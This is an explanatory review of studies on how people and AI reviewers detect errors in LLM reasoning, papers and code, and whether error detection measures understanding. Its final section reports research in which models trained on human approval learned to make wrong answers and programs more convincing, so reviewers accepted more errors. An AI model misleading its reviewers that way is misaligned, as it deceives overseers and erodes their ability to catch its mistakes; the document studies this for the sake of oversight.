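*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* compares ordinary step-by-step text with three interactive formats. One of its examples asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom with ten 6-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. A correct explanation converts 60 inches to 5 feet and 120 inches to 10 feet, then multiplies to get 50 square feet. A made-up example of the kind of error the researchers used is converting 60 inches to 6 feet.

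The text version gives the reasoning in paragraphs. The step-through version shows one step at a time, next to a summary of the numbers in the question, and gives each quantity its own colour. The program version turns each step into a line of simple code. The graph version puts each quantity in a box and connects the boxes with arrows, so the reader would see an arrow from "60 inches" to "6 feet".

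The errors came from an existing dataset with nine kinds of mistake, including wrong calculations, wrong unit conversions, contradictory steps and missing steps. The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates and excluded four who were extremely fast or slow. The remaining 125 students each used one format and judged ten explanations, one with each kind of mistake and one correct. Students who called an explanation wrong also had to name the faulty step.

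| Format | Judged correctly | Located the faulty step | Mean time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Step-through | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats beat text on both accuracy measures, and the differences among the three in judging explanations were not statistically significant. The first column is weak evidence, though, because someone who called all ten explanations wrong would score 90%, better than the average for any format. Each student saw only one correct explanation, so the study provides very little evidence about false alarms. The researchers chose this mix because they wanted each student to see every kind of mistake and thought that a balanced set of 18 explanations would tire people.

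At least part of the gain is probably an improvement in sensitivity, because suspicion alone is harder to reconcile with how often students located the faulty step. The explanations had four to seven steps, so a random guess at the faulty one would be right at most a quarter of the time. If the graph had only made students flag every explanation, and they had guessed at random wherever they would otherwise have failed, their location rate would have risen from 66% to at most 75%, but students with the graph reached 85%.

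The diagram itself may not have caused the improvement, because all three interactive formats also had the summary and the coloured quantities. A list of the right numbers next to the reasoning makes a wrong number easier to spot. The rates are averages over nine kinds of mistake, so they don't show whether any format helped with missing steps. A diagram might help much less with a moral argument, which has few quantities to put in boxes.

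There is no good evidence that the formats saved time. Times varied widely between students, and no two formats differed significantly. The researchers report a significant overall difference in time, but they give the same test statistic for accuracy and for location. Three different measures are very unlikely to produce the same value, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors.

### Adding an AI's criticism

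In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People had written some of the summaries to mislead. Readers who had the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed.

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), using both naturally occurring bugs and bugs that people had inserted on purpose. Their critic models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. A person working with a critic reported fewer of these false alarms than the critic did alone. False alarms can do harm, because a programmer who believes the critic may change code that was already correct.

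More recent tools are designed to support their criticisms with evidence. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a program for inspecting chains of thought that can run to more than a hundred steps. It splits the chain into sentences and identifies which earlier sentences each one relies on. It checks factual claims by searching the web, and checks logic by translating each inference into formal statements and passing them to a solver, a program that tests whether the conclusion follows. The reader sees a map of the chain with the suspicious sentences in red, along with later sentences that depend on them.

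ReasonDiag was designed to miss fewer errors at the expense of more false alarms. It flags a factual claim if its sources conflict or if it finds none, and it treats even a small logical leap as an error. In a test on 13 long chains with natural errors, which human annotators had marked sentence by sentence, it found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, found 66% when simply asked whether each sentence contained an error, and 43% of its flags were right.

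ReasonDiag seems to find more errors because it flags sentences more readily, rather than because it is better at telling wrong sentences from sound ones. Suppose a chain has 90 checkable sentences, about the average in the test, and ten of them are wrong. At these rates, ReasonDiag would catch eight errors and wrongly flag 18 sound sentences, while the simple question would catch between six and seven errors and wrongly flag nine sound sentences. Both have a *d′* of about 1.6. ReasonDiag also has no clear advantage in *d′* if the chain contains five or 20 errors.

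The tool can still be useful, because a person can check its flags and the evidence behind them. In interviews with 16 users, one mathematics student traced a wrong answer through a 97-step chain to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Users rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, though one said that working out the cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning. But the study had no group without the tool and reported no count of the errors people found, so it measured only how helpful the tool seemed.

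### Giving AI models the readers' question

If people struggle to check AI reasoning, a developer might have another model do it instead. Park and colleagues gave six models the pictures and chains of moral reasoning that their 800 participants had seen, and asked the same general question about errors. The models flagged 70% to 94% of the contradictions, 50% to 88% of the hallucinations and 30% to 68% of the omissions.

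Asking the model again doesn't help much. In five runs on 50 chains of each kind, it flagged every contradiction every time, but flagged omissions in only 28% of attempts. It missed 58% of the omissions all five times.

The wording of the question made a large difference. The researchers compared the general question with one that defined the three kinds of flaw and another that also told the model to check for a missing premise. The *d′* values here come from the published hit and false-alarm rates.

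| Question | Clean chains wrongly flagged | Omissions found | *d′*, omissions | Contradictions found | *d′*, contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 20% | 31% | 0.35 | 75% | 1.52 |
| Defines the three flaws | 20% | 79% | 1.65 | 98% | 2.90 |
| Also asks about missing premises | 50% | 90% | 1.28 | 82% | 0.92 |

With the general question, the model was worse than the human readers (*d′* = 0.75) at detecting omissions. Defining the flaws raised its sensitivity, because it found far more of them without flagging more clean chains. Telling it to look for missing premises mostly made it flag more chains. It found a few more omissions but wrongly flagged half of the clean chains, and its *d′* fell for both kinds of flaw.

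The middle row probably overstates how well the model finds flaws. When the researchers made the flawed chains, they had a model judge check each one for the intended flaw and made a new edit if the judge didn't find it. This would have removed some of the flaws that are hard for a model to see. The researchers then tested a model on the remaining flaws, using much the same definitions. Human annotators later confirmed that nearly all the sampled flaws were real, but their check couldn't account for the hard ones already discarded.

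Park and colleagues also note that a model finds omissions more reliably when the person asking already suspects them, but a second reviewer is most needed for errors nobody has thought of.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on longer documents. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 kinds of error that ranged from faulty statistics to unjustified causal claims. The models found nearly all the errors in his first set, so to make the test harder he had to delete information as well as insert mistakes. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

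He then ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. These are some of the results:

| System | Errors found, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no extra reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 |
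| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The original papers had flaws of their own, so a comment that doesn't match a planted error may still be right, and nobody checked those comments. The comment counts give only indirect evidence of how common false alarms were. GPT-5.5 at high effort made about 51 comments per paper, of which about seven matched planted errors. Systems that commented more also tended to find more planted errors, as expected if they differed partly in how readily they flag problems. GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning was an exception, making 192 more comments than the high-effort version and finding five fewer errors, but Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of that size.

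The general-purpose models together found 91 errors, and adding the commercial services raised the total to 93. Pooling different systems helps because they miss different errors, whereas running the same model three times found nothing extra. But pooling also combines their false alarms. Suppose two reviewers make independent mistakes, and each catches 77% of flawed items and wrongly flags 23% of clean ones, which is a *d′* of 1.5. If a person treats an item as flawed when either reviewer flags it, the pair catches 95% of flawed items and wrongly flags 40% of clean ones. Their joint *d′* is about 1.9, so the pair distinguishes flawed items from clean ones better than either reviewer alone, despite the extra false alarms.

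The eleven systems in Litvak's main results made 3,641 comments in total, or 364 per paper. Many must be duplicates, but an editor who wanted all 93 catches would have to sort through the comments.

All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statements about preregistration (publishing the plan for a study before collecting the data) and about having reported all measures and exclusions. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and reported only the one that gave the result they wanted. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing statements, but none of the systems did. Litvak connects this to AbsenceBench, a test in which models had trouble identifying text removed from a document even when they had the original.

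AI reviewers may still notice some omissions, since some of the other 93 errors may also have been deletions. A checklist of what a given kind of paper should contain would probably help, because it would replace an open search for missing content with specific questions. Judging by the omission-targeted question in the study by Park and colleagues, a checklist might also lead to complaints about papers that left something out for good reason.

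The counts are also somewhat uncertain because an AI judge decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only a sample of its decisions. He didn't check all 100 errors by hand either. According to Litvak, a group at the University of Chicago got a similar result when it planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, and its best system found 71.6% of them.

### A checker that complains less

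In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a more cautious system. One run of GPT-5 looks for objective mistakes in a paper, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions, and a second run removes false alarms. The instructions exclude matters of judgement, such as whether the experiment was good.

The researchers made three altered copies of each of five AI papers they had helped write, planting six mistakes in each copy. The checker found 60% of the 90 mistakes, averaged over three runs. It did best on mathematics (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%), such as a mention of the wrong table.

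To estimate how often their checker was right, the researchers ran it on published papers and examined 316 of the problems it reported in 60 of those papers. They agreed with 263, or 83%. That is a much better record than ReasonDiag's, but the two systems did different jobs, and the researchers were judging their own checker. They also chose only papers in which it had reported at least one serious mistake, and those papers may not be typical.

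The checker flagged about five issues per paper in this sample, a tenth as many as GPT-5.5 at high effort flagged in Litvak's test. Its lower hit rate may partly reflect this difference. Nobody can calculate its *d′* without a false-alarm rate for the papers with planted mistakes.

Bianchi and colleagues ran the checker on 2,500 published AI papers. It reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99% of the papers. They consider this count conservative because the checker misses mistakes, and fault seeding allows a rough estimate of how many. If 83% of the reported mistakes are real, the checker found about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. If it finds 60% of real mistakes, the true average is about 6.5.

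### Rejecting sound work

An AI reviewer often receives an account of how another AI system reached its answer and what it checked. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a convincing account leads the reviewer to pass bad work. They used five models on 19 tasks and analysed 4,551 judgments.

In one task, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville that is within budget and has good food and good service. The reviewing model sees four candidates, a set of customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. The recommended restaurant either meets all the criteria or fails exactly one, such as price, and one of the reviews always reveals the failure. The researchers kept all of this the same and changed only the assistant's account of its checking. There were four versions:

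1. no account
2. a four-step summary
3. a longer account that goes through the criteria one by one and declares each satisfied
4. the same account plus a claim to have re-examined one criterion, which for flawed recommendations was the one the restaurant failed

The worry proved unfounded for these tasks. The models rejected 99.3% of the flawed recommendations when given no account and 100% when given a long one. In 98% of these rejections, they also correctly named the criterion that the restaurant failed.

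The models also rejected many good recommendations, more often as the accounts got longer. In the most susceptible model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. Part of the problem was that the reviews didn't name the restaurant, which was the model's stated reason in about 60% of the false alarms. When the researchers added the names, that reason disappeared and the false-alarm rates fell, though they still rose with the length of the account.

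| Model | No account, no labels | Longest account, no labels | No account, labels | Longest account, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The columns with labels are the fairer test, because without labels a reviewer can't tell which restaurant a complaint is about and so has some reason to withhold approval. A system that passes on the source of each piece of evidence would avoid this problem.

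Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, were much steadier. Without labels, their false-alarm rates rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, respectively, and neither rise was statistically significant. But the margins of error are wide enough to include an effect as large as the average for all five models, so the study doesn't show that these two are unaffected by missing labels.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the longer accounts shifted the criterion but didn't change sensitivity. The shift in criterion is clear because the models rejected far more good recommendations and couldn't reject many more bad ones. The evidence on sensitivity is weaker because the flaws were so easy to find. Without labels, the pooled *d′* was 2.42 with no account and 2.68 with the longest. Each figure rests on 285 judgments of flawed recommendations, of which the models got about four wrong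 with no account and none with the longest. A confident account might still hide harder flaws, which the researchers say they haven't tested.

They attribute the shift to the claims of having checked rather than to length, partly because the longest account wasn't the most damaging for Qwen, which wrongly rejected 98% of the good recommendations with the third version and 96% with the fourth. But both rates are so close to 100% that the difference between them can't show much. A simpler explanation is possibly that an account that covers the criteria one by one prompts the reviewer to look for proof of each. With labels, about half of the false alarms came from models rejecting a restaurant because no review confirmed that it met some criterion. Park and colleagues' question about missing premises may have had a similar effect. A reviewer that treats missing confirmation as an error will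 find more omissions, but it will also reject sound work that doesn't prove every point.

Confidence ratings would help filter out false alarms from some models but not others. Gemma's average confidence was 16 points lower (out of 100) when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation than when it correctly accepted one. Qwen's was nearly the same in both cases, at 94.4 and 94.9.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that if half of the recommendations are flawed, showing the reviewer a detailed account is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 2% are flawed, a miss would have to be over 700 times as bad, given the same error rates. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them flawed, even the steadiest model, working without the account, would catch all or nearly all of the flawed ones but wrongly reject about 216 of the 980 good ones. About 8% of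 its rejections would be right, the same share as for Park and colleagues' human readers looking for contradictions, although those readers would miss six of the 20.

### Sensitivity, criterion or speed?

The evidence for greater sensitivity to errors is strongest for the graph interface, because its readers could say where the error was. Giving AI reviewers a clear definition of the possible flaws apparently raised their sensitivity, and pooling different models probably does too. ReasonDiag's extra flags, the instruction to look for missing premises, and the long accounts of checking mainly changed how readily errors were reported. Reporting errors more readily can still be worthwhile when misses are serious, provided that someone has time to deal with the false alarms.

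None of these studies shows that an aid saves people time. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper to run as a reviewer. But an editor who spent two minutes on each of its 51 comments would need about an hour and 40 minutes per paper, and would still have to look for what it missed.

Most of the recent studies test either people or AI reviewers, so they don't show what happens when a person uses an AI reviewer's comments. A sensible experiment would give people flawed and clean explanations, with and without the AI's comments, and ask them to locate any error. The comments might not improve sensitivity, since the AI's recommendations in Benk and Miller's study measurably shifted only people's criterion. Readers given a long list of AI complaints might likewise become more suspicious of everything, or start to ignore the list.

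## Does finding the error show that the person understood?

Often it doesn't, because people can find a planted error without understanding the explanation. They can also understand the explanation and still miss the error or let it pass. In the most direct check so far, 31 researchers took an exam on one of their own papers and on a stranger's. They were about equally accurate on the planted-error questions they answered about each paper, but they did much better on their own paper when they had to give reasons.

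A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers want it to measure. Hit rates and *d′* measure how well people find planted errors, but not whether they find them by understanding the explanation.

### Seven readers of one explanation

Suppose an AI system gives this invented account of a drug trial:

1. In the trial, 100 patients took the drug and 100 took a placebo.
2. Sixty patients on the drug recovered and 45 on the placebo, a difference of 15 percentage points.
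3. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1 to 29 points.
4. The interval does not include zero, so the trial is evidence that the drug helps.

A confidence interval is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. When zero lies outside it, the data would be surprising if the drug did nothing. The experimenter plants an error by changing step 4 to "The interval includes zero, so the trial is not evidence that the drug helps." A reader who follows the explanation should see that zero isn't between 1 and 29, and that the conclusion is therefore wrong.

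| Reader | What the reader does | Reports an error? | Understands the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse who has seen the drug work | Rejects the conclusion without looking at the numbers | Yes | No |
| A copy editor | Notices that step 4 is clumsier than the rest | Yes | No |
| A patient who takes the drug | Dislikes the conclusion and complains | Yes | No |
| A bored volunteer | Clicks "yes" at random | Yes | No |
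| A statistician in a hurry | Draws the right conclusion from step 3 and skips step 4 | No | Yes |
| A trusting student | Sees the conflict but assumes the system knows something that she doesn't | No | Yes |
| A cautious doctor | Suspects a mistake but reports only what he is sure of | No | Yes |

If the experimenter also asked what the error was, the nurse, the patient and the volunteer would probably fail. The copy editor would still pass a test that required only the location, because the clumsy sentence is the flawed one. Even someone who gives a correct reason may not understand the explanation. A person who knows no statistics can point out that zero isn't between 1 and 29 without knowing why it matters whether the interval includes zero.

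Reporting the error is evidence of understanding only to the extent that people who understand the explanation report it more often than people who don't. Suppose half of the readers understand the drug explanation, and 80% of them report the error, compared with 40% of the others. Then 80/(80 + 40), or 67%, of the readers who report it understand the explanation. If readers must also name the error, the two rates might fall to 70% and 5%, and 93% of the readers who succeed would understand the explanation. But about a quarter of the readers who miss the error understand the explanation under either rule.

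Understanding a text can make a reader miss the planted error. Before some of their stories, Winograd and Johnston showed children a picture of a church or a circus and asked what they might see there. They expected this to help the children notice the sentence that didn't belong. In the church story with the teacher, it made both good and poor readers less likely to notice it, apparently because it made Sunday school easier to think of. The children who thought of Sunday school had understood the story in a reasonable way, but their misses counted as failures.

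Winograd and Johnston add that readers may assume the writer made a slip and ignore it. *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty* (2019), a study of misspelled words, notes that errors often go unnoticed in normal reading and do little harm to understanding. A proofreader who catches every misspelling doesn't necessarily understand the text better than someone who catches none.

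### Trying the test on people who ought to understand

There is no trusted measure of understanding to validate a planted-error test against. According to *Readability Research* (2021), reading comprehension is a standard metric that "lacks a standard instrument of measurement". Researchers usually write their own questions, which may ask readers to recall a fact, connect separate parts of the text or summarise it, and a reader could do well on one kind of question and badly on another.

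Researchers can instead compare people expected to understand the material with people expected not to. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig did this with computer code in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Each of their 35 participants wrote one short program alone, produced another with help from a language model, and read only the task description for a third. The researchers then planted four or five changes in each program, such as turning a plus into a minus, and asked participants to find them.

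| Code | Changes found | Share of finds that people remembered | Share of marks that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 59.3% | 2.4% |
| Written with a language model | 80.0% | 34.3% | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | – | 12.7% |

People who rated their understanding of a program higher also found the changes faster, as one would expect if the scores reflect understanding.

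But people found many of the changes in their own code because they remembered what they had written. Excluding those, participants found only about 36% of the changes in their own code and 53% of those in the code they had produced with a language model. They may well have been able to work out the remembered changes too, so the lower figure doesn't show that they understood their own code less. The score can't separate memory from understanding. Oertel and colleagues concede that they "cannot be sure that finding mutations [the planted changes] actually measures code comprehension". Every program also contained changes, so nobody had to judge an unchanged one.

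### An exam on one's own paper

*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) proposes an exam for people who submit research papers, because AI now lets them submit papers they don't understand. The study comes closest to directly testing whether planted-error questions measure understanding, because it uses them alongside other kinds of question.

Each of the 31 researchers took one exam on a paper they had helped write and another on an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before. They had 15 minutes per exam and could consult the paper. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote eight questions for each paper, two from each of four families, and an automated grader scored the answers from 0 to 100.

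| Family | What the researcher had to do | Mean score, own paper | Mean score, unfamiliar paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Choose which version of a claim the paper contains | 85.5 | 71.0 |
| Unstated rationale | Explain a choice that the paper doesn't justify | 36.8 | 14.5 |
| Background knowledge | Define a concept that the paper relies on, and say why it matters | 41.8 | 17.7 |
| Failure mode | Name a realistic condition under which the finding or method would get worse, and say why | 34.5 | 5.7 |

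Participants averaged 49.7 on exams about their own papers and 27.2 on exams about unfamiliar ones. The area under the ROC curve for telling the two kinds of exam apart was 0.90. For the planted-error questions alone, it was 0.595, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Removing those questions raised it to 0.934, so the exam distinguished the two kinds of paper better without them.

Even the 0.595 is too high, because the researchers left more planted-error questions unanswered on the unfamiliar papers, and each unanswered question counted as zero. Among the questions they answered, they got 53 of 60 right on their own papers (88%) and 44 of 51 on the unfamiliar ones (86%), calculated from the published percentages.

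Payan and colleagues think that performance on these questions "may mostly reflect attention". Several participants said they could search the paper for the terms in the question. To prevent guessing, the researchers had instructed the model to use only facts that appear once in the paper, to match the options in length and technical register, and to discard any question that an expert in the field could answer without having read the paper. Participants could still look up the answers, and the researchers recommend dropping these questions.

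This result doesn't count against every planted-error test, because the researchers never had to find what was wrong with an argument. One question was which of four survey scales had a certain reliability score, and anyone who could find the right sentence could answer it. The equivalent in the drug example would be asking whether the interval in the trial report ran from 1 to 29 or from 2 to 31. Spotting that step 4 contradicts step 3 takes at least some reasoning. The closest match to the reliability question in Park and colleagues' study is the hallucination, where a reader checks whether the ambulance is in the picture.

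The questions that required reasons can also underrate a reader's understanding. A careful reader who understood every line might be unable to explain an unstated choice that an author can explain because they made it. That difference is useful in an exam meant to check authorship, but people who read an AI's explanation did not write it. The comparison also assumes that authors understand their own papers, but three participants scored higher on the unfamiliar paper than on their own.

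Knowledge of the field might also explain some of the scores. Payan and colleagues gave about half of the participants an unfamiliar paper from their own field and found no significant advantage over the rest. But with so few people, we can't rule out an advantage of up to about 13 points, more than half of the 22-point gap between participants' own papers and unfamiliar ones. Sixteen participants also disagreed with some of the grading, and one objected that the grader had rejected their account of something they had invented themselves.

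One participant had an AI walk them through the whole unfamiliar paper, then scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper. This is a single case, and they had spent only ten minutes preparing. But if they had rated the AI's walkthrough right after reading it, they might easily have said that they understood the paper.

### Flaws that leave every step true

A planted error usually makes one statement false, but many bad arguments contain no false statement. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) studied an automatic detector that checks a model's reasoning on maths problems. Only 32.9% of the failed attempts contained a false equation that the researchers could locate. In the others, every equation was true. In one case, the model multiplied 16 eggs by the three eaten at breakfast, which the problem didn't call for, and did everything after that correctly.

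The detector flagged 12% of the attempts in which the model correctly carried out a wrong plan, compared with 18.3% of correct attempts. Most people would probably question why the eggs were multiplied, but a reader who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong either.

Arithmetic errors are the easiest to plant, and they mainly test whether people check the steps. To test whether people know what the steps are for, an experimenter could plant a flawed plan. In the drug example, step 2 could compare the patients who finished taking the drug with all the patients on the placebo. Every number could be accurate, but the comparison would be unfair, because the patients who stopped taking the drug may have been the ones it wasn't helping. To notice this, a reader has to understand why the trial had a placebo group. The omissions in Park and colleagues' study come closest to this kind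 of flaw, and readers caught those least often.

### The argument on the page and the process behind it

Finding an error shows, at best, that a person understands the argument in the text. They may still not understand how the model produced the answer.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 grade-school maths problems. They then deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite the sentence they were studying. If its meaning changed, they concluded that the deleted sentence had influenced it.

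Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. They saw a model's reasoning up to a target sentence and had to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they saw the start of what the model wrote after that sentence was removed. They were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best score was 48%. Neither experience with AI nor spending longer on a question made a detectable difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time.

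One question was about a model working out the price of 16 glasses when every second one is discounted. After reaching $64, the model wrote, "Wait, is that right?" At least half of the participants thought this question depended on the step that calculated the discounted price. It depended on the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without that sentence, the model went straight to stating the total. Readers could not have discovered this by checking the arithmetic, however carefully they did it.

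A wrong answer on this test can also come from understanding the argument well. In a question about sheep, the model's target sentence multiplied Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get the number in Charleston. Most participants chose the earlier sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which the multiplication uses. But the model had repeated that fact just before the target, so deleting the first mention changed nothing. Levy and colleagues measure influence narrowly, by deleting a single sentence, so they miss its influence when the text repeats what it says.

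People averaged 20.9% on Qwen's reasoning, which is below chance, and 37.8% on DeepSeek's. Random guessing wouldn't produce scores so consistently below chance, so people were probably following a sensible rule, such as choosing the sentence that the argument needs, that often gave the wrong answer for Qwen. This supports the distinction between argument and process better than it supports the researchers' broader claim that such models are "a new kind of language-users". The researchers studied only two models, and only on easy maths problems.

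A planted error in the text tests only whether people understand the argument. Suppose the AI system decided that the drug helps because it had seen favourable news stories about it in training, and then wrote the four correct steps. There would be no error to find, and a reader who checked every step would still be wrong about why the system gave that answer. Planted bugs, such as the hospital tag on the X-rays, and Karvonen and colleagues' edits to the prompt test whether people can learn something about how the system reached its answer. Someone could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so a good score for finding errors in a chain of thought is no evidence that the person can tell what the model relied on.

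### What a sound test needs

An experimenter needs five things before a hit can count as evidence that a reader understood the argument. The drug explanation shows how each would work.

1. Clean items, so that the experimenter can separate skill from suspicion. Some should have the unwelcome conclusion. If the interval ran from −2 to 26, it would be right to say that it includes zero and that the trial is not good evidence. Readers who dislike that conclusion would then raise false alarms as well as score hits.
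2. Edits that read as smoothly as the original. The experimenter can reword a step in the clean version too, so that both versions contain an edited sentence. A useful check is to show other people only the two versions of step 4, without the numbers, and ask which one contains the planted error. If they do better than a coin toss, the wording gives the error away.
3. Flaws that outside knowledge can't reveal. An invented drug stops the nurse from recognising the right answer. The flaw should also lie in how the steps fit together, since a reader may know that a single fact is wrong. Some participants could see only the conclusion, and if they reject it as often as people who read the whole explanation, the steps aren't what gives the error away.
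4. A request to locate the flaw and explain it. This should come after the yes-or-no question, so that it doesn't prompt people to look harder. A further question, such as what the conclusion should have been, would catch the reader who sees that zero isn't between 1 and 29 but doesn't know what that means. Written answers need a clear marking scheme, judging by the complaints from the researchers who took the exam on their papers.
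5. A measure of prior knowledge, such as a short quiz on confidence intervals. If it came just before the test, it would tell readers what to look for, so it is better to give it afterwards or some weeks earlier. The experimenter can then compare people who knew equally much to begin with.

Park and colleagues' test largely met the first two requirements but not the other three. The maths test did ask undergraduates to locate the error, but it was weak on the first and third requirements.

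These requirements also make the test less like ordinary use. A nurse who rejects a wrong conclusion because she has seen the drug work is doing something valuable, but she can't do that when the test uses an invented drug. The test can therefore be a good measure of whether she understood the explanation but a poor measure of whether she would catch the system's mistakes on the ward.

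## Is error detection the measure of understanding that matters most for safety?

It probably is when a person is the last check on an AI system's work and nobody can easily test the result. In other settings the claim is too strong, because automatic tests, other reviewers and limits on what the system may do can also stop errors. The argument for the claim runs as follows:

1. People stay in charge of AI systems so that someone can catch what goes wrong.
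2. Catching it requires telling sound output from unsound output.
3. A person who can explain how a system works, or predict what it will do, but who misses its errors therefore fails at that job.
4. So anyone who tests people's understanding for the sake of safety should test, above all, whether they find errors.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker defend the second premise, arguing that oversight reduces risk only if the overseer reliably detects errors. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises show only that an overseer must be able to detect errors, not that this is the ability that matters most.

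The argument is also about doing a job, so it matters less here that people can catch an error without having understood the explanation.

### What European law asks of overseers

The first two premises have a legal counterpart in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as remote biometric identification. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor it "in view of detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act lists detection as one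 of several abilities and doesn't rank them.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses that the Act lists in an annex. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their designs change significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

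The EU AI Act sets no hit rate or other score that overseers must reach. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the Act's duty on automation bias hard to enforce, and criticises the Act for focusing on suppliers when a system's design and setting also cause the bias.

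Being aware of the bias may not protect people from it. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a randomised trial in which wrong recommendations from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had taken 20 hours of training in AI literacy. A regulator who checked only whether they had completed the training would have learned little about whether they could catch an error. The regulator would learn more from a detection test, if it counted false alarms as well as hits.

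### Errors that survive because people approve them

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute give a reason to expect that error detection will get harder. Their paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, is about plans to have AI agents do the research needed to make later, more capable AI systems safe.

Developers train models partly on human ratings, which makes the kinds of output people rate highly more common. Reviewers rate an output badly when they spot an error, so the model learns to avoid that error. If they miss an error, the output can still earn a high rating and training doesn't discourage the mistake, so the errors that remain are mostly ones reviewers miss.

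Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, or 60% overall. If training removes exactly the errors they catch, 5 obvious and 35 subtle errors remain. Equally skilled reviewers would then catch only 37.5% of the remaining errors. The work has still improved, because the number of errors reviewers miss has fallen from 40 to 25. This kind of training becomes dangerous if people trust the work more than the improvement justifies, or if the model learns to make its errors more convincing instead of making fewer.

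Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that models trained on human approval, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can learn to make their errors more convincing. In a reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. The 35 reviewers, hired online, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Reviewers saw outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgments.

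| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Arguments that a model of human judges found convincing | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading | Answers like those that chatbot users prefer | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

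The models got hardly any better at the tasks themselves. In the first row, reviewers ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

The reviewers seem to have become worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones (lower sensitivity, in signal detection theory), not just more lenient. In the programming task, their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, and their overall error rate rose by 14.4 points. The share of correct programs barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. If the reviewers had only become more lenient, they would have approved more of the correct programs too.

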